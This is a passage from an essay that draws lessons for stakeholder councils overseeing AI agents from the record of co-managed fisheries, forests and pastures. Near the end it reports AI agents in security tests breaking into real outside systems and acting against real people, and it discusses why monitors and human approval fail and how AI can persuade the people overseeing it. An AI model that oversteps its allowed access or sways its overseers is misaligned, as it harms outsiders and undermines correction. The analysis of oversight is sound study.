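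If researchers had measured only the patrolled paths, they might have called the trial a modest success. Displacement could affect any council that controls part of a larger forest, so there is reason to be careful with other forest studies that count trees only inside the managed area. It doesn't follow that monitoring caused displacement in the other five countries, since villagers who pump groundwater from a single well, for instance, may have no other source of water.

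The trials lasted only about a year, which is a short time for a forest to change and probably too short for social norms to change. They also tested monitoring without giving anyone new power to make or enforce rules, so they are better evidence about the effects of information than about the effects of councils.

### Planned grazing in Namibia

The programme in Namibia came closer to setting up a council. Pastures in the country's northern communal areas had suffered from growing herds and from boreholes that earlier governments had drilled with little thought for the grass. Between 2010 and 2014, the government and its partners tried to fix this by helping the people who kept cattle manage the land together. Communities elected committees of five to ten members, which organised grazing, kept records and ran a local fund that the programme matched. Members combined their cattle into larger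 herds and moved them between pastures according to a written plan, to give the grass time to recover.

Coppock, Crowley and colleagues (2021) evaluated the programme in *Cooperation in the Commons*. They had randomly assigned 19 large areas to it and 19 to a comparison group. They surveyed more than 1,200 herd managers when the programme ended and again two years later, visited grazing areas to check the answers, sampled plants and soil, and weighed nearly 20,000 cattle.

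Eight of 13 social indices improved under the programme, including grazing plans, adherence to them, community governance and collective action. Seven of these gains remained two years after support ended. The programme did not increase trust or cattle sales, and by 2016 there were more disputes, partly over who could use the new water points and the grass people had saved.

The pasture got no better, and on four of ten measures it got worse. Neither the cattle nor household finances showed any clear benefit. The table gives the results for the comparison areas and what they imply for the programme areas once the estimated effect is added:

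| Measure | Comparison areas | Programme areas |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who planned grazing with others (2014) | 22% | 50% |
| Managers who combined their cattle with others' (2014) | 38% | 72% |
| Ground under plant cover, wet season (2016) | 45% | 37% |
| Fresh plant matter, wet season (2016) | 459 kg/ha | 338 kg/ha |
| Sites with heavy grazing, wet season (2016) | 13% | 25% |
| Sites with heavy grazing, dry season (2016) | 46% | 56% |
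| Managers who had seen uninvited herds in the past year (2016) | 16% | 23% |

The evidence for some of these differences is weak. A gap in plant matter this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. But a programme meant to save the grass should have produced differences in the opposite direction, and the increase in heavy grazing is much less likely to be due to chance.

Coppock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the programme increased grazing. People who hadn't joined, from inside and outside the area, brought their animals onto the improved pastures. The researchers found no sign that local people kept more herds or more cattle per herd. The pastures attracted non-members because the programme had upgraded water supplies at 84 sites and persuaded its members to leave some grass uneaten for the dry season. The committee had no effective way to keep non-members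 out.

The researchers rightly call part of this speculation, since an increase of seven percentage points in sightings doesn't show how many cattle came or how much they ate. The programme also taught people to herd cattle in tight groups, which might leave more patches heavily grazed even without visiting cattle. Coppock and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the range was slow to respond. Its soils were badly degraded, and most of its forage came from annual grasses, which vary a lot from year to year. This could explain why the grass didn't improve within two years, but not why it did worse than in the comparison areas.

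The trial has other limits as a test of councils. Only 37 of the 52 grazing areas measured in the programme zones had formally enrolled, which would dilute any effect, good or bad. The programme also combined the committees with boreholes, loans, training and subsidised bulls, and the evaluation can't separate their effects. If the boreholes attracted the visitors, the same committees without boreholes might have done less harm, though fewer people might have joined them.

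Planned grazing had better results in northern Kenya. A programme run by the Northern Rangeland Trust set grazing zones and schedules that fitted the way people already moved their livestock, and 3ie reports less bare ground and more forage. But unplanned settlements and a growing population broke up the range and made it harder to reach water.

### How far a council's authority reaches

The results are easier to understand in light of what put the most pressure on each resource and whether local people had any power over it. In Namibia, much of the pressure seems to have come from cattle owned by people outside the scheme. On the reefs, the pressure came from traders, distant buyers and households with no other income, and sometimes from intruders in faster boats. In Uganda, the cutters may well have been villagers, but the monitors covered only part of the forest within walking distance.

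Suppose a pasture can sustain 1,000 tonnes of grazing a year and cattle are eating 1,200. Members of the grazing committee own the cattle that eat 700 tonnes, and other people own the ones that eat 500. The committee asks members to cut their share by 20 per cent, and every one of them does. That saves 140 tonnes. What happens next depends on the other herds:

- If they eat what they ate before, the total falls to 1,060 tonnes, which is better but still too much.
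- If they eat the 140 tonnes that the members left, the total stays at 1,200.
- If a new borehole also lets them stay longer and eat another 100 tonnes, the total rises to 1,300.

In every case the members took part, accepted the rule and obeyed it completely. To solve the problem alone, they would have to give up 200 of their 700 tonnes, or nearly 29 per cent, and hope that strangers' cattle didn't eat any of it. If the cattle did, the members might reasonably stop giving it up after a year or two.

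A council's reach depends on enforcement as well as legal boundaries. The reef communities with exclusive fishing rights had legal authority over outsiders but couldn't catch them. Maine's lobster fishers and Washington's salmon tribes did better because they, or the state behind them, could restrain other people too. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009) likewise argue in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* that local management is more fragile without support from higher levels.

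This counts in favour of outside limits, but only if the outside body controls the people whom the council can't. The catch limits for gag grouper and amberjack apply to everyone who fishes for them in the Gulf's federal waters, including people who have never been to a council meeting. A limit that applied only to members of the Namibian committees would have failed for the same reason their own rules did.

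Elite capture explains rather little about the condition of the resource. Wealthier reef users gained more, but neither the grass in Namibia nor the forest in Uganda seems to have deteriorated because a local elite bent the rules. A council can be honest, popular and well attended but still govern too small a share of the problem to improve the resource.

Reach is an after-the-fact explanation, though, and none of these studies was designed to test it. They differ in many other ways, including how long they lasted and how quickly the resource can recover. In the six-country trials, monitoring also had its largest effects where overuse was most severe, so the severity of overuse could matter as much as who was responsible for it. A fairer test would assign help to some communities alone and to others along with all their neighbours. If reach explains the results, the whole groups should do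 clearly better. Coppock and colleagues similarly suggest that a programme covering every grazing area would have faced fewer incursions. Eisenbarth and colleagues suggest wider patrols, or patrols with unpredictable routes.

### Why participation and satisfaction can't prove control

In Namibia, the pasture deteriorated even though participation was high and feedback was strongly positive. Councils often present high attendance and good survey results as evidence that they work.

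Fisheries research has a similar gap. Whitehouse and Fowler (2018), in *Meta-analysis reveals that fisheries co-management alters socio-economic outcomes*, combined results from 17 co-managed fisheries, based mostly on people's own ratings before and after the change or in places with and without it. Their main results were:

| What people rated | Change under co-management |
|---|---|
| Their control over the resource | 48% higher |
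| Compliance with the rules | 43% higher |
| Their influence on decisions | 37% higher |
| Their participation | 35% higher |
| Condition of the resource | 21% lower |

People's sense of control over the fish improved the most, but they thought the condition of the fish had worsened. Ratings of conflict, household income and access to the fishery showed no consistent change.

These ratings do not show that co-management harms fish. Ten of the 17 fisheries were in the Philippines, and the ratings are opinions rather than counts. Governments often try co-management as a last resort, so many of these stocks may already have been falling and might have fallen further without it. The larger review by d'Armengol and colleagues found more gains in fish than losses. The ratings do show that people can feel more in control of a resource they believe is in decline.

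Members may also be satisfied for reasons other than the condition of the resource. Namibian herders could get cheap bulls, training and a better water supply, and interviews suggested that the prospect of water was one reason some of them joined. A herder with better water could reasonably praise the programme even if the grass were thinner. A survey of members also leaves out outsiders who damage the resource.

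Compliance is closer to control, but how close depends on what the rule requires. A village that already rests on Sundays might comply perfectly with a ban on Sunday fishing, and so might a village that sets twice as many nets on Monday. A survey would find high compliance in both villages, even though the ban had not increased the number of fish in either.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. When hardly anyone monitors the wells, as in parts of Brazil, there is little reason to expect monitoring to save water. Poor attendance can likewise explain why a council has failed, but a well-attended council has not necessarily succeeded. People may also value a say in decisions for its own sake, and Coppock and colleagues count better governance as a possible benefit in itself. That is reasonable, but a council that promised to restore a pasture should still report on the pasture's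 condition.

Finding out whether a council controls a resource requires measuring the resource before and after the council starts work, inside its area and just beyond the boundary, and comparing the results with similar places elsewhere. It also helps to estimate how much damage comes from people who don't have to obey the council. Satellite images have made measurement fairly cheap for forests, but reefs need divers, and Whitehouse and Fowler found that many fishery programmes couldn't afford even basic measurements at the start. Attendance costs almost nothing to count, which is probably one reason so many programmes report it.

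## Do councils change their rules in time?

Good measurements help only if someone changes the rules when the results are bad. Supporters of councils expect them to do this early, because users notice trouble before officials do, while skeptics expect members to put off any change that costs them money. Councils have done both, and whether they are free to do nothing seems to matter a great deal.

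### How a rule goes out of date

Suppose a council lets its members take 100 tonnes of fish a year, a fifth of a 500-tonne stock. Over ten years, warmer water shrinks the stock to 300 tonnes. The limit is still 100 tonnes, but that is now a third of the stock. Drift often happens this way, without anyone relaxing or breaking the rule, and perhaps without the council ever discussing it.

Keeping an old rule is also easier than changing it, because keeping it requires no vote. To change it, someone has to propose the change, win a vote and often hold a public consultation. A tighter rule costs members money straight away. Waiting for another year of data can be reasonable at any one meeting, but a council that keeps choosing to wait can delay a change for a decade.

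Adaptive management is supposed to prevent this by making revision routine. Managers write down what they expect a rule to do, then check the results against it. Duck hunting in the United States is a well-known example of the full cycle. Since 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service has chosen each year's mallard hunting rules from a few prepared packages of varying strictness. Competing models predict how many ducks there will be the following spring. Staff then count the ducks, give more weight to the models that came closest, and use those weights to help choose the next package.

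The cycle can fail at several points. The money for monitoring may run out. The council may measure every year without having agreed on a trigger (a figure at which it will act), so its members argue each time about whether a bad result is bad enough. Or the council may agree on a trigger and still not act when the figures pass it.

### How often managers complete the cycle

The ecologist Carl Walters helped to develop adaptive management, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failures when he reviewed its record in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). Of more than 100 attempts, most had failed in that managers never carried out an experiment, and the few experiments that went ahead had serious problems with monitoring. Walters blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit how uncertain they were, and a shortage of people willing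 to do the hard work of running such a programme.

*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) searched the research literature more systematically. It found 1,336 articles, but only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those articles described 54 projects, and just 13, about a quarter, had published monitoring data. Most of the projects were also short.

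These counts may make managers look worse than they are. Walters was looking for deliberate, large-scale experiments, so he would not have counted a council that shortened the season after a bad year. Some agencies monitor for years without publishing anything. On the other hand, the projects that researchers write up are probably better than average. Neither review examined stakeholder councils separately, so neither shows whether councils learn faster or slower than other managers.

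*Adaptive governance good practice* (Sharma-Wallace, Velarde and Wreford, 2018) lists methods that help adaptive governance, including collaboration, leadership and collecting data that feed into decisions. The managers of the American lobster fishery tied their data to a decision more closely than most, but that decision was not kept.

### A trigger for lobsters

Maine's lobster zones and their elected councils are part of a larger system, in which the coastal states from Maine to Florida coordinate their fishing rules through the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC). Ten states, NOAA Fisheries and the New England fishery council each have a vote on its lobster board. The catch ceiling that Congress imposed on the eight regional councils doesn't cover lobster. The board relies mainly on size limits, trap limits and v-notching, in which fishers cut a notch in the tail of an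 egg-bearing female so that others know to throw her back.

From 2012, surveys found far fewer young lobsters settling on the seabed in the Gulf of Maine, and the board's scientists warned that catches could eventually fall. In 2017, Patrick Keliher, then Maine's fisheries commissioner, proposed more protection for breeding lobsters. The board adopted a plan in May 2023, after almost six years of analysis, debate and postponement, according to the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC).

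The plan, called Addendum XXVII, was meant to make the next decision automatic. Scientists would combine several surveys into one index of lobsters just below the legal size, most of which fishers could expect to catch within a year or so. The board considered triggers between 32 and 45 per cent and chose 35. If the index fell that far below its 2016–2018 average, the minimum legal shell length in the Gulf of Maine would rise in two steps, from 82.6 to 85.7 millimetres. Only half the females in this stock are mature at 86.2 millimetres, so even this small increase would let many more of them breed before anyone could keep them.

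In October 2023, five months after adopting the plan, the board learned that the index had fallen by 39 per cent, which was past the trigger. The figure came from surveys up to 2022, so the number of young lobsters had already fallen past the trigger when the board voted. The first increase was due in June 2024. The board postponed it until January 2025, to give the states time to talk to Canada and manufacturers time to make new measuring gauges, and then postponed it again until July 2025.

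In February 2025 Keliher moved to repeal the size increases, though he told the board that repeal was "absolutely the wrong thing to do" (ASMFC, *Proceedings of the American Lobster Management Board*, 2025). He couldn't make the rule without the consent of a state advisory council, and he didn't have the votes there. Some fishers had attacked him and his staff so fiercely at meetings that people who supported the increase kept quiet. Cheri Patterson of New Hampshire seconded the motion, but noted that the index was now down by about 44 per cent and thought little time remained. She said her state had met little resistance when the board first adopted the plan, largely because nobody had expected the trigger to matter so soon.

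Nine states voted for the repeal that May, none voted against it, and New York and NOAA Fisheries abstained. The meeting's minutes, published as ASMFC's *Proceedings of the American Lobster Management Board* (2025), record that the board rejected a proposal to make Maine, New Hampshire and Massachusetts return with agreed positions by early 2026. Adding that deadline would have required another round of public comment, and the first size increase would have taken effect in the meantime. The board removed the size increases in three months, after taking almost six years to adopt the plan.

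### Why the fishers objected

Fishers objected to raising the American minimum size in large part because Canada was not raising its own. Canadian fishers could keep smaller lobsters, and in some disputed waters they fish alongside Americans. Lobster worth hundreds of millions of dollars crosses the border in each direction every year, and "chicks", the smallest market category, make up about half of the American catch by weight. Fishers feared that if only the United States raised its minimum size, Canada would take over much of the market for chicks, and Canadian boats might catch some of the lobsters that Americans had thrown back. In some of Maine's zones, fishers said they would have accepted the increase much more easily if Canada had joined.

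Many fishers also doubted that there was a problem. They reported seeing more undersized lobsters, and they thought catches were falling because fewer people were fishing. The number of fishing trips in Maine did fall, from a peak of around 250,000 a year to under 200,000. That could explain a smaller catch but not why scientists' surveys found fewer young lobsters. The fishers had a stronger objection, that the surveys missed places where they now worked. Much of the fishery has moved offshore, and the stock has declined more near the coast.

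The increases would also have reduced catches at first. ASMFC's *Modeling Impacts of Addendum XXVII Gauge and Vent Size Changes* (2026) estimates that if they had begun in 2019, the weight of lobster landed would have been 6.6 per cent lower in the first year, 5.1 per cent lower in the third and 0.8 per cent lower in the fourth, then about 6 per cent higher every year after that. Even if the second year brought no loss, the early losses add up to 12.5 per cent of a year's catch. At 6 per cent a year, fishers would have needed at least two more years to make that up, so they would have broken even no earlier than the end of the sixth year. A fisher planning to retire in four years would have lost money, and a young one with a large boat loan might not have been able to wait for the gains.

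Some of their complaints were about the design of the plan. Fishers told Maine officials that nothing in the plan would loosen the rule if the lobsters recovered. Others wanted smaller increases over more years. A few remembered that a size increase in the 1980s had helped. A plan with smaller increases and a way to reverse them might have survived, though it probably would still have needed Canada's cooperation.

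The episode fits poorly with the idea that people comply with rules they helped to make. Maine's fishers had elected zone councils and many meetings, and they used them to resist a rule intended to protect their own future catch. It's hard to call this elite capture, since the opposition was broad and the fishers would themselves lose future catch if they are wrong. But the board chose the industry's short-term interest over the purpose it had set for itself, and it left the size limit unchanged while the stock declined.

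### Lobsters since the repeal

In October 2025 a new scientific assessment found that the Gulf of Maine and Georges Bank lobster stock had fallen 34 per cent since its 2018 peak. Fishers had removed an average of 46.5 per cent of the stock each year from 2021 to 2023, just above the overfishing threshold of 46.4 per cent. According to ASMFC's *American Lobster*, the assessment recommended that the board immediately begin a management strategy evaluation, in which scientists, fishers and officials agree on goals and test possible rules in a simulation. Maine DMR's *Statement from DMR Commissioner on ASMFC American Lobster Benchmark Stock Assessment* notes that the level of overfishing "did not prompt immediate action" by the board.

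The board had some reason to stay calm. A difference of 0.001 is well within the uncertainty of such estimates, and there were still about 202 million lobsters, well above the 143 million below which scientists would call the stock depleted. The board did ask its scientists to estimate what the repealed increases would have achieved. Maine cast the only vote against the request, according to the draft minutes in ASMFC's *American Lobster Management Board* (2026).

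The simulation results came back the next spring. With all the changes in place, the total weight of breeding lobsters would have been about 46 per cent higher, and fishers would have removed around 40 per cent of the stock each year instead of 47 to 50 per cent. That would probably have ended the overfishing. According to ASMFC's *Proceedings of the American Lobster Management Board* (2026), Tracy Pugh, who chairs the scientific committee, said in May 2026 that the real increases could not have changed the assessment's finding, because they would have begun after 2023, when its data ended. The simulation also did not test whether more breeding lobsters would produce more young ones, which was the plan's purpose.

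Scientists still update the index every year, but it is now called the "Combined Recruit Index" and no action depends on it (ASMFC, 2026). The latest value was 44 per cent below the peak, though the index had levelled off. By May 2026, seven months after the assessment called for the strategy evaluation to start immediately, the board had approved a steering committee for the evaluation but had not adopted a new size rule.

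Leonard (2026), in *Decline in baby Maine lobsters is warning to the fishery, study finds*, has since reported on a University of Maine study that found a worrying 80 per cent drop in baby lobsters in midcoast Maine. This is hard to reconcile with the official counts of young lobsters, which had improved from their lows in the 2010s. Lobsters take about four to nine years to reach market size, so fishers may not know until the 2030s whether the study or the official counts were right.

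The repeal didn't settle the trade problem either. Canada announced a 25 per cent tariff on American lobster from 8 September 2026, according to the Boothbay Register's *Maine Lobstermen’s Association warns Canadian tariffs could devastate Maine’s fall lobster fishery* (2026). Canadian buyers take about half of Maine's lobster in the autumn.

The board had wanted to avoid repeating the decline in southern New England, where landings peaked at 21.8 million pounds in 1997 and now make up about 1 per cent of the American total. The board cut traps and introduced seasonal closures there after assessments in 2009 and 2015, when the stock was already severely depleted. It later considered further measures to increase egg production but dropped them because they seemed unlikely to help much. Warm water and disease caused much of the decline, so earlier limits might not have saved the southern fishery,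 but waiting left the board with few useful options.

### The Great Barrier Reef

The lobster board at least made its decision in public. Control can also weaken while the institutions remain in place, as it did on Australia's Great Barrier Reef.

A federal authority has run Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park since the 1970s. Over time, state agencies, local advisory committees and groups working with farmers on polluted runoff took on parts of the job, and UNESCO monitored the reef as a World Heritage site. For a while, this system could make difficult decisions. In 2004, the authority raised the share of the park closed to fishing from under 5 per cent to about a third, despite strong objections from some fishers.

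Tiffany Morrison traced the history of the reef's governance system in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef* (2017), using interviews, economic data and organisations' records. Between 1975 and 2011 the system grew into a stable network covering threats from the sea, the land and the climate. But Morrison identified at least ten types of change that affected it from 2005 onwards. Some came from outside and caused drift, while others were deliberate and threatened to turn the system to different purposes. The network stayed dense and stable but became less effective.

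Two decisions from those years illustrate the pressure. In 2013 Queensland relaxed its limits on clearing trees, which help keep soil from washing out to the reef. In January 2014 the park authority itself approved the dumping of about three million cubic metres of dredged material from a port expansion inside the park. The developers dropped that plan after a public outcry, and the government banned such dumping in 2015. Pressure from UNESCO, which had been considering whether to list the reef as in danger, probably helped.

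Glenn De'ath and colleagues estimated in 2012 that coral cover had also fallen, from 28 per cent of the reef's surface in 1985 to 13.8 per cent in 2012. Storms and coral-eating starfish caused most of that loss, and in 2016 extreme heat killed much of the remaining coral in the north. An Australian authority can't control storms or the world's emissions, so the loss of coral alone is poor evidence that the authority was doing its job badly.

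Anyone who counted institutions would have missed the weakening. Suppose ten agencies protect a reef and each has 20 inspectors. Budget cuts leave each with 12, so the total falls from 200 to 120, but there are still ten agencies. If the government answers its critics by creating a task force, there are eleven. On paper the system has grown, and each agency can assume that another one is checking the farms. Morrison warned that growing complexity can hide declining effectiveness in this way. It would be more useful to count inspections, refused permits and the amount of sediment in the water, and to compare those figures with earlier years. (Capture of forest harvests, which also grew over time, would be just as invisible in a list of institutions.)

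### Cod in the Gulf of Alaska

Some councils act within months. A marine heatwave warmed the Gulf of Alaska from 2014 to 2016, and in the summer of 2017 a government survey found about 70 per cent fewer Pacific cod than two years before. That December the North Pacific council accepted a cut of about 80 per cent to the 2018 catch limit. Two years later scientists estimated that the breeding stock had fallen below a fifth of its unfished size. An existing rule, designed to leave enough cod for endangered sea lions, then closed the federal fishery for 2020. The fishery reopened in 2021 with a low catch limit.

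In 2020, Steven Barbeaux and colleagues called the episode a stress test of fisheries management. The council passed in that it followed its own rules at great cost to fishers. It is less clear whether the council acted early enough for the cod, because the heat had already killed most of the missing fish and the stock kept falling after the first cut.

Unlike the lobster board, the North Pacific council votes on its catch limit for cod every December, so nobody had to start a special process to change it. The law barred the council from exceeding its scientists' recommendation, and the council couldn't repeal that law, whereas the lobster board had written its own trigger and could delete it. The cod had also disappeared suddenly, which fishers could see in their own catches, while lobster fishers were still landing a lot of lobster and heard mainly about a future decline.

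The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Alaskan council reacted to a loss that had already happened, while the lobster board was trying to prevent one. The North Pacific council also acted in advance in 2009, when it closed American waters in the Arctic to commercial fishing before any large fishery had started there. But hardly anyone was earning money from those fish yet, so the decision was much easier than asking thousands of Maine fishers to throw back part of their catch.

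### How long a rule change takes

The cases so far give a rough idea of the interval between a warning and a new rule:

| Warning | What managers did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Survey finds far fewer Alaskan cod, summer 2017 | Cut the catch limit from January 2018 | About 6 months |
| More cranes eat crops at Kristianstad, 1997 | Began putting out grain in 1998 | About 1 year |
| Secretary reports overfishing of gag grouper, 2022 | Made a permanent cut in 2024 | About 2 years |
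| Southern New England lobsters reach low levels, 2003 | Tightened rules after the 2009 assessment | More than 6 years |
| Fewer young lobsters settle in the Gulf of Maine, from 2012 | Adopted a trigger in May 2023 | About 11 years |
| Lobster index passes the trigger, October 2023 | Repealed the size increases in May 2025 | No increase after 19 months |

These few cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that councils can adjust an existing limit in months, usually need a year or two to make a new rule, and can take a decade to pass a rule that many members oppose, if they pass it at all. The Kristianstad group acted quickly partly because feeding cranes cost the farmers little and required no new law.

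Whether a delay is too long depends on how fast the resource changes. Two years is fairly short for lobsters, which need at least four to reach market size. But in the Gulf of Maine, eleven years passed before the board adopted a trigger, long enough for lobsters that settled in 2012 to grow up, breed and be caught. Most of the Alaskan cod, by contrast, disappeared between two surveys. Even six months would be slow for an AI agent that its deployer can change overnight.

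## How an AI agent differs from a fishery or a forest

A fishery council can restrain fishers but not fish, and a forest council restrains people who cut wood or graze cattle, so nearly all the evidence about co-management is about controlling people. It applies most directly to the deployer of an AI agent and to the users who instruct it. For example, requiring a retailer to check refused refunds by hand is much like requiring fishers to keep their boats in port in May.

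The agent itself is harder to place. For a retailer whose agent handles refunds, the comparison runs roughly like this:

| In a fishery | With a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Fishers and boat owners | The retailer and, to some extent, customers who instruct the agent |
| Boats and nets | The agent |
| The fish stock | Customers' money and data, and the time staff spend fixing mistakes |
| A catch limit | A cap on what the agent may do without a person's approval |
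| Patrols and fish surveys | Logs, tests and complaints |

The closest counterpart to an AI agent in a fishery is a boat, but an agent chooses many of its own steps, while a boat goes where its skipper steers it. Even if a council persuaded the retailer on every point, the agent might still do something that neither of them wanted. Fisheries provide hardly any evidence about that problem.

Deployers also differ from fishers. Maine's lobster fishers work among competitors who can watch them, and they all lose if the stock collapses. When a refund agent wrongly turns a customer down, the retailer keeps the customer's money. Ostrom's argument that users will protect the resource they depend on is therefore weaker for deployers, although a retailer that treats people badly may eventually lose their business. But one company is much easier to inspect than thousands of fishers.

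### Boundaries

Clear boundaries are the first item on Ostrom's list. Within a single company, an agent's boundaries can be clearer than a fish stock's. A refund agent with access to one order database and one payment account can reach only those, provided the access controls work.

The boundary becomes less clear when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the rules that any two interacting agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may put their agents into a shared marketplace under agreed rules, or an agent may meet strangers' agents on the open internet, where no common authority exists. A council attached to one company has less reach in each successive case.

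Companies told Reid and colleagues that they mostly used agents for internal work that staff could check, or gave customer-facing agents a narrow job with strict limits. But some members of the public now use their own agents to deal with companies. The refund agent may be bargaining with one that nobody on the retailer's council can restrain. Namibia's grazing committees had a similar problem with cattle whose owners had never joined.

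### Complete logs that belong to the deployer

Measurement should be easier for an AI agent than for a fishery. Scientists have to estimate a lobster stock from surveys, and no fishery has ever had a complete record of what its boats did, but a deployer can record every message an agent sends and every tool it uses. These logs don't capture everything that happens as a result, so a council would still need to hear from people like the tenant who knows that the plumber never came.

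A complete record can be too large for people to read, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in 2026. Its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found nothing else as serious.

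A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years to review them all. Any council that wants to use full logs will therefore depend on AI to read them, and a model that reviews transcripts from its own model family may miss the same problems as the model that produced them.

The deployer also owns the logs, which removes much of the advantage. Even professional evaluators often work with what a company chooses to show them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers expected later reviews to have different terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators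 need the same access as employees, because until recently they often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo hopes to do such work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the complaint is plausible.

A group of tenants would have less expertise and bargaining power than either organisation. Unless their council had a right to see the logs, a landlord could withhold them as easily as the treasurer on Lake Victoria withheld the beach unit's books.

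### Speed and copies

An AI agent's speed makes a council's work much harder, since even quick councils have taken months to change a rule. Suppose a refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day and wrongly refuses one in a hundred. In the 90 days between quarterly meetings, it would turn away 1,800 customers who were owed refunds. A clerk who handled 40 requests a day and made mistakes at the same rate would turn away 36.

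Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a person approve each important step often fails as a safeguard. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can properly review them, and people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying attention. Overseers may also lose the skills they need to spot a mistake, because the agent does the work that kept those skills fresh. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, many of which concern older kinds of automation. Even so, it gives a council good reason to doubt a deployer's assurance that "a human is always in the loop".

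A council could instead decide in advance which conditions should stop the agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* calls for automatic containment that acts as fast as AI systems do. The automatic closure of Alaska's cod fishery worked similarly.

A company can run thousands of copies of one agent, and Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw will then appear in all of them, which is unlikely among employees who think for themselves. If three companies use the same model, one fault could defeat all three and their councils at once, which weakens Ostrom's case for having several authorities. But a correction can also reach every copy at once, whereas each boat in a harbour has to change its nets to meet a new mesh size.

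A correction works only if it reaches the agent in time. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A council's rule could fail in the same way, even if the rule itself was good. The council would also need to test the agent again whenever the deployer changed the model, because results from the old version might be as out of date as a fish survey from before a heatwave.

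Ostrom's graduated sanctions don't work on an AI agent. A fine or suspension can discourage a fisher from cheating again, but an agent has no income or licence to lose, so penalties have to fall on its deployer.

### Undoing mistakes and switching the agent off

Decisions about an AI agent are mostly easier to reverse than decisions about a fishery, where a council cannot bring back cod that have already been caught. A retailer can try an agent on one customer in a hundred, pause it after a bad result or go back to last week's version.

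A pause can also come quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests in 2026 after agents took action against real people outside the exercise. It reported the incident in August. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). However, AISI was pausing its own work and had no customers to lose.

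Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Once it has placed an order, the supplier may ship the goods and hire subcontractors. Once it has sent a customer's medical details to another company, nobody can remove them from that company's systems. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final, which gives people time to cancel but reduces the speed that made the agent attractive.

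A council would be weakest at getting an agent stopped, because the deployer controls the off switch. Switching off an agent takes far less effort than patrolling a coast, but the deployer saves money while the agent runs. Stopping it may also get harder over time. A retailer that has dismissed its refund staff can't easily do without the agent for a month, just as a fisher with a large boat loan can't easily skip a season. To get an agent stopped, a council would need the backing of a regulator, a court or a contract, much as Maine's lobster rules needed the state's threat of closure.

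### An agent can influence the people who oversee it

These differences are all matters of degree, and people who manage quotas or forest patrols would recognise most of the problems. A larger difference is that an agent, unlike a fish stock or a forest, can form a picture of the people who govern it, including what they know and are likely to object to, and use that picture when writing to them. Fishers can do this too, and lobbying is an old problem for councils, but an agent might also answer members' questions, summarise the evidence and draft the meeting papers.

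Language models are good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of humans moved people, compared with a chat about something neutral, and how much further the AI moved them:

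| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they stood to win up to £1,000. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. People were also bad at noticing which claims were false.

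This suggests that a council should limit how much an agent may write to its members and how fast. That would reduce the agent's influence to about that of a very good debater, which is still considerable. Waiting before a vote would also help, because among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But waiting that long would make the council's problem with speed even worse.

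Getting people to act may be a bigger risk than changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI system. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An agent with no goals of its own, following a deployer's instructions, could therefore affect a close vote by getting sympathetic members to turn up, and a survey of members' opinions might show no change.

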